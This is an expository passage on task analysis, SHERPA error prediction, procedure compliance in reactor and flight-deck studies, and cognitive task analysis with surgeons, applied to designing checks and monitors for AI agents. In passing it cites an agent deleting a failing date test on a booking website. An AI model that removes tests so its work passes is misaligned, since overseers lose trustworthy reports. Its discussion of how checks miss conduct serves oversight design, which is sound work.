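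### What a task analysis is for

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews how well a reactor's design suits the people who will run it. Under its guidance for these reviews, NUREG-0711, the designer lists the functions that keep the plant safe, assigns each to people, to automatic systems or to both, and then analyzes the tasks that fall to people. The analysis covers the alarms, information, decisions, actions, communication and workload in each task. The designer also identifies which tasks operators can do in any order or in parallel, which need a fixed sequence, and which depend on a condition. The plans in a hierarchical task analysis contain similar information. For the most important actions, the designer must compare the time operators need with the time available in an accident.

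The results inform staffing, displays and controls, procedures and training. Reviewers also use them to check that the control room provides what each task requires.

Automation is changing the tasks that analysts study. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, expect operators of advanced reactors to spend most of their time supervising automatic systems. Task analyses for these plants have to cover how operators understand what the automation is doing, and the rare manual tasks for which they may be out of practice. Clerks who supervise an invoice agent could also get out of practice at processing invoices themselves.

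CWA has had a similar role in defence. Naikar used it when Australia was buying an airborne early-warning aircraft, which carries a radar and a crew that tracks and directs other aircraft. She and a colleague judged manufacturers' proposals by how well they supported the purposes and functions in an abstraction hierarchy, as well as by what each piece of equipment could do. She and other colleagues then used the early phases of CWA to design the crew before anyone had flown the aircraft.

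### From a task tree to a table of errors

Human reliability analysis comes closer to checking conduct than these uses in design, because analysts use it to predict how people will get a task wrong. Hussey and Atchison's *Hazard Analysis of Interactive Systems* divides the analysis of operator error into four steps: analyze the task, identify the errors, find ways to reduce them, and quantify the remaining risk.

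*KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) places THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, in the first generation of methods for estimating human error probabilities. The analyst draws the task as a tree of events that branches wherever someone might fail, then multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a clerk forgets to compare the quantities on 1 invoice in 100, and a supervisor misses 1 in 10 of these omissions, 1 invoice in 1,000 goes through unchecked. This multiplication holds only if the two people fail independently. More errors will get through if the supervisor looks less carefully because the clerk is reliable, or if an AI agent's reviewer is another copy of the same model.

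SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, which Embrey introduced in 1986, relies on ratings instead of precise probabilities. It has eight steps:

1. Write an HTA of the task.
2. Classify each operation at the bottom of the tree as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection.
3. Go through a standard list of errors for that class and keep the credible ones. A check, for instance, may be missing, incomplete or made on the wrong object.
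4. Describe the consequence of each error.
5. Work out whether a later step could put it right.
6. Rate its probability as low, medium or high.
7. Rate how critical it is.
8. Propose a remedy.

*What is an error?* describes the last five steps in this form. Applied to part of the invoice tree, SHERPA might give this table:

| Operation | Class | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Probability | Criticality | Remedy |
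|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Find the purchase order | Retrieval | Finds an order with a similar number | Compares the invoice with the wrong order | At 3.1, if the items differ | Medium | Medium | Require the number to match the one on the invoice |
| 3.1 Compare the item, quantity and price | Check | Skips a quantity | Pays for chairs that never arrived | None before payment | Medium | High | Have a separate program repeat the comparison |
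| 4.1 Get the manager's approval | Communication | Gives the wrong total | The manager approves the wrong amount | At 4.3, if the program compares the amounts | Low | High | Copy the total from the stored invoice |
| 4.3 Enter the payment | Action | Pays too much, by paying twice | The company loses £4,800 | Only if the supplier returns the money | Low | High | Refuse a second payment for the same invoice |

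Nearly all the remedies in this table are checks that a program could run. The recovery column helps the analyst decide which checks should block an action and which can wait until the run is over. If the agent finds the wrong order, the comparison will probably expose the mistake, so a warning may be enough. Nothing reliably catches a second payment, so the check for one has to run before the payment goes out.

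SHERPA helps less with conduct that isn't a faulty version of any step in the tree, such as deleting the failing date test on the booking website. The table also depends on the analyst's predictions, and experimenters have since measured how accurate such predictions are. Harris, Stanton and colleagues noted in *Using SHERPA to predict design induced error on the flight deck* that none of the existing techniques had been validated for aviation.

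Medicine uses the same methods. Nuffield Trust's *Error reduction in medicine* (2017) includes HTA and SHERPA, along with techniques from other industries. Xiao and colleagues take two examples of error from a study of dispensing, both involving warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A pharmacist may pick the wrong drug when filling one patient's prescription or when filling the dispensing cabinet. SHERPA would class both as selection errors, but the first puts one patient at risk, while the second could affect everyone whose warfarin comes from that cabinet. The second error therefore deserves a stricter check.

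The NRC's database of human error rates, which analysts build partly through task analysis, also draws on medicine. One of its entries, reproduced by Xiao and colleagues, gives an error rate of 50 per cent for dispensing decisions where staff had no plan, policy or procedure for the situation. The same entry also lists inadequate time and training, so it can't show how much a procedure alone would have helped.

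### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

When a reactor shuts down in an emergency, the operators use written procedures that specify which readings to check, how to interpret them and what to do. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, asked whether following these procedures is enough. They filmed crews at two plants in training simulators and analyzed 38 runs of four emergencies designed to include complications that the procedures did not fully cover. Most crews did well, but in each emergency at least one crew failed to identify the source of the problem.

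One step had operators check whether the pressure in all the steam generators was "stable or increasing", in order to detect a broken one, which would lose pressure. In one emergency, six crews reached this step with the pressure falling because they were cooling the plant themselves. Read literally, the step required them to return to the beginning of the procedure. Five of the six counted the falling pressure as stable and went on, following their training and the procedure's background documents. A program that enforced the written step would have raised a false alarm for all five. An analyst working only from the procedure could not have known about this exception.

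In another emergency, crews lost the supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor, restored it by an unusual route, and then had to return to an earlier procedure. Some of its instructions no longer suited the situation. Three of them concerned the water supply and "safety injection", which pumps extra water into the reactor's own cooling circuit:

| Instruction | Crews it applied to | What they did | Outcome |
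|---|---|---|---|
| Close the feedwater valves | 8 | All left them open | Right, because closing them would have cut off the restored supply |
| Start safety injection if the pressure is below 1,830 pounds per square inch | 7 | All declined | Right for five crews, wrong for two with an undetected leak |
| Start safety injection if the water level is below 4% | 5 | One complied, three declined, one did not consider it | No crew had a leak, so none needed the injection |

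The crews were right in 13 of the 15 decisions to set aside the first two instructions. They often gave short reasons, such as one supervisor's explanation that the open valves were "how we are feeding the generators". Before declining safety injection, crews usually looked for signs of a leak, considered what injection would do and consulted one another. The one crew that complied with the third instruction also took a risk, because unneeded injection could have delayed the recovery or cut off the water again.

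A leak and deliberate cooling both lower the pressure, and the two crews that decided wrongly attributed the whole drop to cooling. One of them later noticed another warning sign and started the injection. In the other crew, four of the five members knew the scenario in advance and left the reasoning to their supervisor, who still had not recognised the leak when the simulation ended. Expert estimates in the NRC's database put the chance of this kind of error, dismissing critical evidence, at 1 in 4 when the operator has a mistaken expectation and 1.6 in 1,000 otherwise.

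People given discretion did not always use it. One written caution allowed crews to start safety injection if conditions "degraded". At one plant, most crews did not realise that this gave them a choice, and they waited for the plant to reach a numerical limit given elsewhere in the procedures. At the other plant, some crews thought a moderate drop in the water level was enough to consider starting injection. A specification that allows an agent to act "if the situation gets worse" would have the same problem.

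The way the crews handled unlisted actions is a better model. While looking for a leak into a low-pressure cooling system, ten of eleven crews thought of closing a valve that no instruction had told them to close. Six closed it immediately and four waited, three of them because they had no written guidance. Roth and colleagues found that crews considered whether the plant needed the system, whether they could reverse the action, and whether there was another way to do the system's job. A program can often establish at least whether an action is reversible. The booking team could let its agent try unlisted actions on the agent's own copy of the code, which can be restored, but require approval for anything that changes the customer database.

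### How often people depart from procedure, and with what results

Roth and colleagues chose emergencies that would strain the procedures, so their results don't show how often people depart from them in ordinary work. Degani and Wiener (1994), in *On the Design of Flight-Deck Procedures*, observed airline crews, interviewed pilots and managers, and studied accident and incident reports. They describe the gap between procedure and practice by its size and frequency, but don't give an overall rate.

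Some departures from procedure were evidently routine. A pilot left alone in the cockpit above 25,000 feet had to wear an oxygen mask, but Degani and Wiener repeatedly saw pilots ignore this rule. The masks were uncomfortable and, in some aircraft, hard to put back. One first officer avoided the mask legally by asking to stop the climb at 25,000 feet until the captain returned, which probably wasted fuel. In a report to a NASA safety program, a captain who had flown with 20 to 30 first officers estimated that crews completed all of a new set of checklists correctly only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. This is one unhappy pilot's estimate, but it suggests that departures can be the norm when a procedure is badly designed.

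Departures from procedure are also common in accidents. Degani and Wiener cite Lautman and Gallimore's study of 93 accidents that destroyed jet airliners between 1977 and 1984. Deviation from basic procedures was the leading factor attributed to crews, at 33 per cent. In a separate study of 21 accidents, it accounted for 69 per cent of crew errors. Two airliners crashed in the late 1980s after their crews took off without extending the flaps and slats, the wing parts that add lift at low speed. Degani and Wiener note in *Cockpit Checklists* that investigators often cite the misuse or non-use of checklists as a major contributor to accidents.

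These percentages don't show how dangerous it is to depart from procedure. Measuring that would also require knowing how often crews do so on flights that land safely, and airlines seldom hear about those departures. If a third of all flights included a comparable departure, finding one in a third of accidents would not show that departures raise the risk. The investigators tried to identify deviations that contributed to the accident, but they already knew how each flight had ended. Degani and Wiener add that "pilot deviation" can be a misleading label, because the procedure may have been illogical or unsuited to the conditions. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* similarly concludes that researchers should look beyond individual error to failures of whole systems.

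Some emergencies have no procedure. In 1989, part of a DC-10's engine broke up and disabled all the hydraulic systems, which the crew normally used to control the plane. The captain asked for the procedure, and the flight engineer replied, "There is none." The crew improvised a way to steer and crash-landed at Sioux City, and well over half of the passengers survived.

### The case for strict compliance

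Safety researchers such as Sidney Dekker, Andrew Hale and David Borys contrast two models of procedures. In the first, experts work out in advance the best way to do a task, workers follow it, and any departure is an error to be corrected. In the second, a procedure is a resource, and part of a worker's skill is judging how it applies. Managers who hold the second view treat departures as information about where the rules don't fit.

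Roth's emergencies favour the second model, but there are good reasons for strict rules. People under pressure forget things, and with a checklist they don't have to rely on memory to set the flaps. Procedures also let people who have never met work together. Degani and Wiener report that the industry believes an airline could replace a pilot in mid-flight and the work would continue safely. If a first officer makes up his own callouts during take-off, as one did in their observations, the captain has to guess what he means.

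Strict rules are especially valuable when they forbid something dangerous that looks harmless at the time. One airline prohibited crews from selecting an altitude below 1,500 feet above the ground in a descent mode that leaves the engines idling. A first officer selected 400 feet while the captain was changing radio frequencies. When the captain looked up, the aircraft was below its proper path and losing speed, and he had to tell the first officer to stop the descent. A program could check this rule from the mode and the selected altitude, without judging the first officer's reasons.

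Roth and colleagues conclude that even in the simulated reactor emergencies, crews who followed the procedures by rote would eventually have reached instructions that prevented severe damage to the reactor core, although the plant would have deteriorated considerably by then. This protection extended to crews that misdiagnosed the problem, but a crew that relied only on its own judgement would not have had it.

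Aviation often combines strict rules with freedom of method. Degani and Wiener use the word "technique" for a pilot's personal way of carrying out a procedure without violating it. The procedure for one approach to San Francisco required certain altitudes at certain distances but let crews choose how to remember them. One crew entered the points into the flight computer under the names "6000", "4000" and "1900", so that the map display would show each required altitude. Degani and Wiener advise against writing such techniques into procedures, partly because the manuals would become many times longer.

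The argument for discretion is also weaker in an accounts department than in a control room. Reactor operators can't put off dealing with a leak, and the DC-10's crew could not stop flying to ask for instructions. An agent with an unusual invoice usually can stop and ask, and a false alarm may delay a payment and take up a few minutes of a clerk's time. Strict rules make sense there, as long as the agent is always permitted to hand the invoice to a person. They make less sense if the agent is repairing the booking website while customers can't book, because waiting also does harm.

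### Revising the rules, and crediting the analysis

The people who wrote the reactor procedures expected that following them would require judgement. Their background documents warned that returning to an earlier procedure could undo a critical step, as the instruction to close the feedwater valves would have done. In one of the simulated emergencies, crews had no written route from the general procedure for loss of coolant to the one for the kind of leak they faced, but Roth and colleagues note that a later version of the guidelines added it.

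Degani and Wiener recommend a formal channel for such corrections, in which pilots can report problems in writing without fear of punishment and managers reply in writing. The captain who complained about the new checklists said that the company had introduced them without asking pilots and wasn't interested in their views. An agent may not report that a rule makes no sense, so its developers would have to look for such rules themselves. They could log every blocked action, have someone who knows the work review a sample, and change the rules that keep stopping legitimate work. They would also need to review some runs that passed, because a log of blocked actions doesn't include violations that went undetected.

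It is much harder to say how far task analysis contributed to the safety of these industries. NUREG-0711 requires task analysis along with studies of staffing, displays, procedures and training, so a plant's good record can't be credited to any one of them. Roth and colleagues compared crews that used the same kind of procedures, not procedures written with and without a task analysis. In aviation, many of the rules did not come from task analysis. Degani and Wiener found that most flight-deck procedures, like checklists, had not been studied by human factors specialists, although NASA (2016) now includes task analysis among the steps for designing them. Airlines also changed procedures for reasons that had little to do with the task. One wanted its captains at the cockpit door to say goodbye to passengers, so first officers had to do most of a two-person checklist alone.

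## Experiments on analysts and experts: agreement and omitted knowledge

Experiments can come closer than a good safety record to showing whether a particular task analysis was right. Some researchers have had several people analyze the same device and compared the results with what users did. Others have compared surgeons' descriptions of an operation with a fuller list of its steps. Both kinds of experiment test the second link of the chain, from observed work to a written description, where either the analyst or the expert who supplies the information can make mistakes.

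### Measuring agreement

A method is reliable if it gives the same result when the same analyst repeats it or a different analyst uses it. It is valid if the result matches what happens. A method can be reliable without being valid, for example if two analysts learned the same mistake from the same teacher.

To test predictions of error, researchers sort the possible errors into four groups. Suppose an analyst considers 60 errors that could occur with invoices and predicts that 20 of them will. Over the next year, nine of the 60 occur:

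| | Occurred | Did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 8 (hits) | 12 (wrong predictions) |
| Not predicted | 1 (missed error) | 39 (correct rejections) |

One common score, the sensitivity index, averages two proportions: the share of actual errors that the analyst predicted (8 of 9) and the share of the other errors that the analyst left out (39 of 51). Here it is 0.83. Another score, phi, is a correlation for yes-or-no data. It uses all four cells and the row and column totals:

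φ = (8 × 39 − 12 × 1) / √(20 × 40 × 9 × 51) ≈ 0.50

Phi is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for no association, but an analyst who predicts 20 errors when only nine occur can't reach 1. The highest possible value in this case, called phi max, is 0.59.

The sensitivity index makes the analyst look more accurate than the other of the two measures does, because most conceivable errors never happen and leaving them out of the predictions raises the score. It is 0.83 here even though 12 of the 20 predictions were wrong, and adding far-fetched errors to the list of 60 would raise it further.

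### Ten methods and a radio-cassette player

In 1999, Stanton and Young, in *What price ergonomics?*, reported a test of ten popular methods. They trained eight people in each method and observed 30 people using a radio-cassette player. These are four of the results:

| Method | Reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| HTA | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| SHERPA | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Observation of errors | 0.89 | −0.14 |
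| Keystroke-Level Model | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Reliability is a Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Validity is phi for the first three methods and a Pearson correlation for the Keystroke-Level Model. The maximum possible phi was above 0.9 for HTA and SHERPA, so it doesn't explain their low scores.

The Keystroke-Level Model probably did best because it leaves the analyst little to decide, while an analyst writing an HTA must choose how to divide each goal and when to stop. Observers recorded errors very consistently, but their records predicted other people's errors slightly worse than chance, which shows that a method can be reliable without being valid.

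The HTA figures are poor, but specifications based on HTA may not be equally poor, because the analysts were new to the method and studied a single device. However, the reliability figure seems to compare an analyst's first attempt with a later one, in which case agreement between different analysts could be even lower.

Two trees can differ without affecting the checks. One analyst might write "compare the documents" as a single operation and another might divide it into three, yet both could produce the same rule about payment. But if one of them leaves out the supplier check, the difference is serious. A more relevant experiment would have several analysts independently write rules for the invoice agent, run every set of rules on the same thousand traces, and count how often the verdicts differ.

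### Predicting errors with SHERPA

In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber compared SHERPA with unaided judgement and with Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), the technique behind the prohibitions in the invoice task. Three groups of 36 students predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. All the students attended the same training session on human error. One group then relied on its own judgement, while the other two had a further hour of training, one in SHERPA and the other in TAFEI.

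Stanton and Baber compared the predictions with 75 purchases by people who did not know they were being watched. These buyers made nine types of error. Students using either technique predicted more of the nine than students using their own judgement. The SHERPA group made the most correct predictions, but it also made more wrong ones than the TAFEI group. Analysts using SHERPA consider up to ten types of error for each action, and beginners tend to keep too many. TAFEI covers only moves between the machine's states, which kept the number of wrong predictions down.

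In a second experiment, students repeated their analyses on three occasions. The correlations between occasions were moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6.

These results probably overstate how well beginners would do in an office. The students received a finished HTA, so they skipped the step that had produced poor scores with the radio-cassette player. A vending machine also allows very few actions. The SHERPA and TAFEI groups had an extra hour of training, and the additional practice may explain some of their advantage.

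Experts may do much better, though the evidence is limited. Baber and Stanton applied error-prediction techniques to ticket machines, and Stanton and Baber report that the study compared the predictions with more than 300 observed purchases on the London Underground. SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which occurred, while all ten types predicted by TAFEI occurred. Making the predictions took far less time than observing the purchases, but only two analysts took part, both experts in the techniques.

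The observers saw 90 per cent of the error types within the first 20 purchases and no new ones after 75. That is encouraging for anyone deciding how long to watch a simple task, but observers could still easily miss rare errors. If a clerk types a wrong account number once in 2,000 payments, an observer who watches 300 payments has only a 14 per cent chance of seeing the mistake.

For writing checks, wrong predictions matter less than missed errors. If the analyst predicts that an agent will pay an invoice twice and it never does, the rule against second payments does almost no harm. But if the analyst misses an error, there will be no rule to catch it. SHERPA's tendency to predict too many errors is therefore tolerable, as long as someone makes sure that the extra rules don't reject acceptable conduct.

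### Comparing work-domain models

CWA has had less testing of this kind. *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models* (Burns, Bisantz and Roth, 2004) compared independently developed models of two command-and-control environments and found them similar in content and in the types of entry they included. An earlier conference paper, *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, compared models of two naval combat vessels. It found that the models, developed over similar periods, were also similar in scope and content.

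This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The ships were similar but not identical, so nobody can tell which differences between the models came from the ships and which from the modellers. The modellers in the conference paper were also comparing their own work. Even analysts who agree about broad content might still disagree about checks. Two analysts of the booking website could both include "as few wrong bookings as possible" among its values, but only one might list the test server's time zone as something the agent must not change.

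Different training could add to disagreement among analysts. Naikar and colleagues describe differences between two founding accounts of work domain analysis, one by Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Goodstein and the other by Vicente. Analysts who learned from different books may therefore build different models of the same workplace.

Combining several people's analyses seems to help. *Validating the strategies analysis diagram* (2014) tested a formative method, which maps possible ways of working. Individual analysts performed only moderately well, but pooling their results made the method more reliable and more valid. The article recommends that analysts build models separately, then merge them through another analyst or a group discussion.

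Pooling doesn't always beat a single good method, however. In research on errors caused by cockpit design, Stanton and colleagues found that combining several analysts and techniques predicted errors better than three techniques used alone, but not better than a fourth, HET.

Most practitioners don't know how their own methods would do in such tests. Stanton and Young surveyed professional ergonomists in *Is utility in the mind of the beholder* and found that none had documented evidence of the reliability or validity of their methods. More than 15 years after he first called for such evidence, Stanton reviewed books on ergonomics methods and found very little change. Baber and Young (2021), in *Making ergonomics accountable*, still thought there was much to do. So a company that hires an analyst to write rules for an agent should probably hire two and compare their rules before using either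 set.

### Why experts leave things out

Even a perfect analyst depends on what experts can report. Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, such as facts a person can state, from procedural knowledge, which is knowing how to do something. A new clerk may recite "check the currency before the price" while reading each invoice. After several years, the clerk checks the currency first without deliberate thought. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* that practised skills run faster than conscious thought and largely outside awareness, and that their steps blend together. Experts then leave steps out of their descriptions because they no longer have conscious access to them.

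Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts’ Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, interviewed four transplant surgeons, who sometimes found it hard to recall particular cases. Cases in which their skill had prevented a complication did not stick in their memory. This is a problem for anyone collecting prohibitions, because the best clerks may have the fewest stories about things going wrong.

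Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a set of interview and observation techniques for drawing out such knowledge. Morozova and colleagues used a version called Applied Cognitive Task Analysis, which has three stages:

1. **Task diagram.** The interviewer asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps and to point out which of them demand difficult thinking.
2. **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer uses eight standard prompts to ask for examples of expertise. For each example, the expert describes the cues and strategies involved and explains why a novice would struggle.
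3. **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a scenario and explains how to handle it.

Morozova and colleagues had to skip the third stage because the surgeons had too little time. The other two stages still yielded 11 demanding parts of the operation, including judging whether the new liver has an adequate blood supply and knowing when to call for a more senior assistant.

One strategy concerned when to start removing the patient's liver. A surgeon who trusts the colleague retrieving the donor liver, and is confident of its quality, may start before it arrives. A bare list of steps would probably omit this condition. Even after an interview has revealed it, a program could check only part of it. The program could look up who retrieved the liver, but not whether the surgeon was right to trust that person. CTA can therefore make a description more complete without making all of it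 checkable.

### What surgeons omitted

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then had them describe the procedure again from memory. Finally, an interviewer went through the films with them and asked about their decisions.

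From these interviews, the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and another of decision points. They then scored what each surgeon had said while teaching:

| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The article gives 14 decision points in some places and 16 in others, and the percentages fit 16 better. The steps include lubricating the instrument and passing it into the rectum, and the decisions include judging how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm.

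*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar experiment on cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed three experts teaching it and then interviewed them. They also recruited three more surgeons for CTA interviews and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts left out a large part of it:

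| Kind of item | Number on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 per cent of the time. In the interviews, they described an average of 20 items on the list (44 per cent) before the interviewer started using CTA techniques and 31 (66 per cent) with the techniques.

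*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) compared ways of interviewing ten trauma surgeons about how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments available. The researchers chose the tenth at random for a cognitive task analysis (CTA) interview.

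The cognitive task analysis (CTA) description was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the others. Surgeons who relied on memory alone omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. Handling the instruments helped surgeons describe the steps more fully, which suggests that descriptions of office work might easily be improved by interviewing clerks at their own screens with real invoices open.

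The high omission rates for decisions are a problem for anyone writing rules, because a rule based on an expert's account may lack the condition that determines when it applies. Omitted actions may leave the specification without a requirement. For example, a clerk might say "then I pay it" without mentioning that she first phones the supplier whenever the bank details have changed since the last invoice. A rule based on her description would let the agent pay a fraudster who had supplied new bank details.

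### What the omission rates measure

These percentages depend on the lists. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for a colonoscopy, so they built their list from interviews with the same three surgeons. The cricothyrotomy list also came from experts' CTA interviews. In the shunt experiment, an 11th surgeon approved the CTA description, which is a useful safeguard but still one more expert's opinion. The experiments therefore compare one set of reports with another, and don't measure how much the surgeons left out of what the job requires.

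The true rate could be higher, because a step that every surgeon performs without thinking may also be missing from the list. It could also be lower, because a list that combines several people's accounts may contain personal habits. Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, used CTA with 102 anesthesiologists, far more than the usual handful of experts. The anesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and then explained their decisions. An analysis of 64 of the interviews showed that they interpreted and managed the same case in different ways. If surgeons differ as much, some apparent omissions may reflect accurate accounts of a different method.

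In the cricothyrotomy interviews, the average expert described only two thirds of the list, even with the interviewer's help. The missing third may be knowledge that CTA failed to recover, or things that the expert doesn't do.

The samples are also very small. An expert who mentioned one more of the five decisions on the cricothyrotomy list would have scored 20 percentage points higher. Clark and colleagues gave a CTA interview to only one surgeon, so it is impossible to tell how much of the advantage came from the method and how much from that surgeon's ability to explain. Sullivan and colleagues had only one analyst and could not test whether a second would have scored the films the same way.

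Later authors have repeated the results with fewer qualifications. Clark and colleagues reported that surgeons omitted nearly 70 per cent of necessary decision steps, but Morozova and colleagues cite this as almost 70 per cent of the information that novices need. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* states as a general fact that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 per cent of their automated decisions and strategies. Experts probably do omit steps, since three experiments on three procedures all found that they omitted a lot. But these results don't justify assuming that a clerk's account covers only a third of the job.

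A stronger test would compare each surgeon's description with a film of that surgeon operating. Researchers could list the steps in the film and count how many the surgeon had described. This would distinguish forgotten steps from differences in method, at least for visible actions. Decisions would still be difficult to check, because a film doesn't show the options a surgeon considered and rejected.

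### How many experts to ask

Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields under which a valid CTA needs two to five experts. Morozova and colleagues cite a similar figure of three to five. A simple calculation shows why a few might be enough for some purposes and not for others. Suppose each expert's omissions are unrelated to everyone else's. The cricothyrotomy averages would then give this coverage:

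| Number of experts | Decisions mentioned while teaching | All items mentioned in a CTA interview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 66% |
| 2 | 47% | 88% |
| 3 | 61% | 96% |
| 5 | 79% | over 99% |

On this assumption, a second expert adds about 20 percentage points in each column. A third adds 14 points to the decisions but only 8 to the items from CTA interviews.

Real experts would probably add less than this, because people with the same training tend to perform the same steps automatically and forget to mention the same things. The four transplant surgeons never contradicted one another, but they all worked in the same hospital, and Morozova and colleagues acknowledge that local habits could explain the agreement. Local habits could also explain agreement among four clerks whom an analyst interviews in one accounts department.

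Surgeons now have guidance that tries to avoid this problem. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* is a procedure for turning descriptions of operations into tools for judging how well surgeons perform them, which is similar to writing checks for agents. Two to four experts from more than one professional society write an HTA with the help of detailed video analysis. The framework recommends that several surgeons and institutions review the videos. The experts then hold a workshop to identify the knowledge and skills each step requires, along with possible risks and errors. The result serves as the outline for CTA interviews.

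An analyst who combines several experts' accounts into a specification has to decide which steps to require. If the analyst requires every step that any expert mentions, the checks will reject experts who rightly skip some of them. If the analyst requires only the steps that all of them mention, the checks will leave out steps that most experts have stopped noticing. The number of mentions doesn't show whether a step is necessary, so when only one expert mentions a step, the analyst has to ask the others what would go wrong without it. If they answer that nothing would, the step can be optional. If they say they do it too but hadn't thought to mention it, it may well belong in the specification.

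### Whether fuller descriptions improve performance

Trainers use CTA because they expect learners to do better with a fuller account of the task. Morozova and colleagues cite Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's 2013 meta-analysis of CTA-based training as evidence that its benefits are substantial. Sullivan and colleagues knew of two randomised studies in surgery, and in both, trainees learned more from a CTA-based curriculum.

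It is less clear that the extra content was responsible. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that earlier studies did not separate the source of the content from decisions about how to teach it. A researcher who has spent weeks on interviews may also produce a better organised course, with clearer examples and more practice. If that course beats an expert's improvised lecture, the steps the expert left out may have made little difference.

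This problem is easier to solve with AI agents than with trainees. A researcher could give the same model two sets of instructions for the invoice task in the same format, one based on a clerk's unaided account and one that adds what a CTA interview revealed. A third set could add irrelevant details to the clerk's account to control for length. Since each run can start afresh, the researcher could repeat the test hundreds of times without one run affecting the next. The experiment would test whether better checks and instructions, the second link of the chain, lead to better conduct, the fourth.

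### Office experts and AI interviewers

The surgical experiments are an unreliable guide to office work. A surgeon's knowledge is partly manual skill, and "how to do it" can mean how to hold an instrument. An AI agent doesn't need an office clerk's equivalent, such as how she moves between fields on a form. The decisions are more comparable, because a clerk who senses that an invoice looks odd may be as unable to explain why as a surgeon who senses that tissue looks odd.

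Experiments on software experts are scarcer. Sullivan and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Chao and Salvendy that measured how much procedural knowledge analysts acquired from different numbers of experts in diagnosis, debugging and interpretation. Debugging is similar to repairing the booking website, but programmers in 1994 used very different tools, so the experiment would need repeating before anyone relied on its figures today.

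Computers already record much of office and software work, which gives it an advantage over surgery. If a programmer forgets to mention that she ran the date tests in several time zones, the server's log may show it. But the log won't show why she chose those time zones or which repair she considered and rejected. An interviewer could use the log much as Sullivan and colleagues used their films, stopping at each action to ask what else the programmer might have done.

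The time interviewing takes is a large part of the problem. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their small study took about 30 hours, and they cite a figure of 30 to 35 hours of effort to capture one hour of focused expertise. A company with dozens of tasks to specify therefore has an obvious reason to try language models.

Some early research has tested models as analysts. Xiao and colleagues built a system in which four agents divide the analysis of a written case. One identifies the tasks and typical errors, another examines the circumstances, a third works out the mental activities involved, and a fourth looks for time limits. A further stage proposes the attributes needed to look up an error rate, and a human expert accepts or corrects them. Xiao and colleagues report that the system performs well and saves time compared with manual analysis.

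This doesn't show that models analyze work better than people do. Published cases were scarce, so the researchers used language models as well as expert knowledge to create their test data. Experts reviewing a model's answer may also be more likely to accept it than to reach it themselves. And the system began with a written description, so it could not discover what the people in the case had not mentioned. Models have improved a great deal since this work appeared in 2024, but a better model would still have to guess at what the description left out.

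Interviewing is a more promising use of a model, though its benefits are untested. Militello and colleagues had trouble standardising interviews across a large team, and they had to help interviewers overcome social norms that made the interviews less effective. A model could put the same questions to 50 clerks in different companies and keep asking why past the point where a human interviewer would feel rude. But if its questions missed a decision, all 50 accounts could omit it and still agree closely. The model might also fill a gap in a clerk's account with a plausible step that the clerk never takes. It should therefore attach the clerk's own words to every proposed rule, so that she can strike out anything she didn't say.

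## Field studies of office and software work

Interviewers hear about work after it has happened. Lucy Suchman, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, thought that people tidy up events when they describe them, so in the summer of 1979 she taped and transcribed conversations in an accounting office. Field studies like hers test the first link of the chain, which is whether an observer sees how people actually do the work. They also bear on the third link, because they record legitimate behavior that a check would have to allow.

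### An invoice with a missing page

The office paid suppliers on behalf of several sites of a large corporation. Suchman, in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, sets out the procedure as it ran when nothing went wrong:

1. A site's purchasing department issues an order, with copies for the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
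3. As goods arrive, the receiving department ticks them off on its own copy and sends the accounting office a copy of the result.
4. The supplier's invoice arrives by post, and a clerk matches it with the order and the receiving record.
5. The clerk checks the prices, quantities, tax, account numbers and part numbers.
6. If there are no discrepancies, work on the payment begins.
7. Once the office has paid, the invoice, order and receiving record go into the paid file behind a copy of the cheque.

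If the goods came in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the order and returned the order to the temporary file. The order therefore also served as a running record of what the company had paid.

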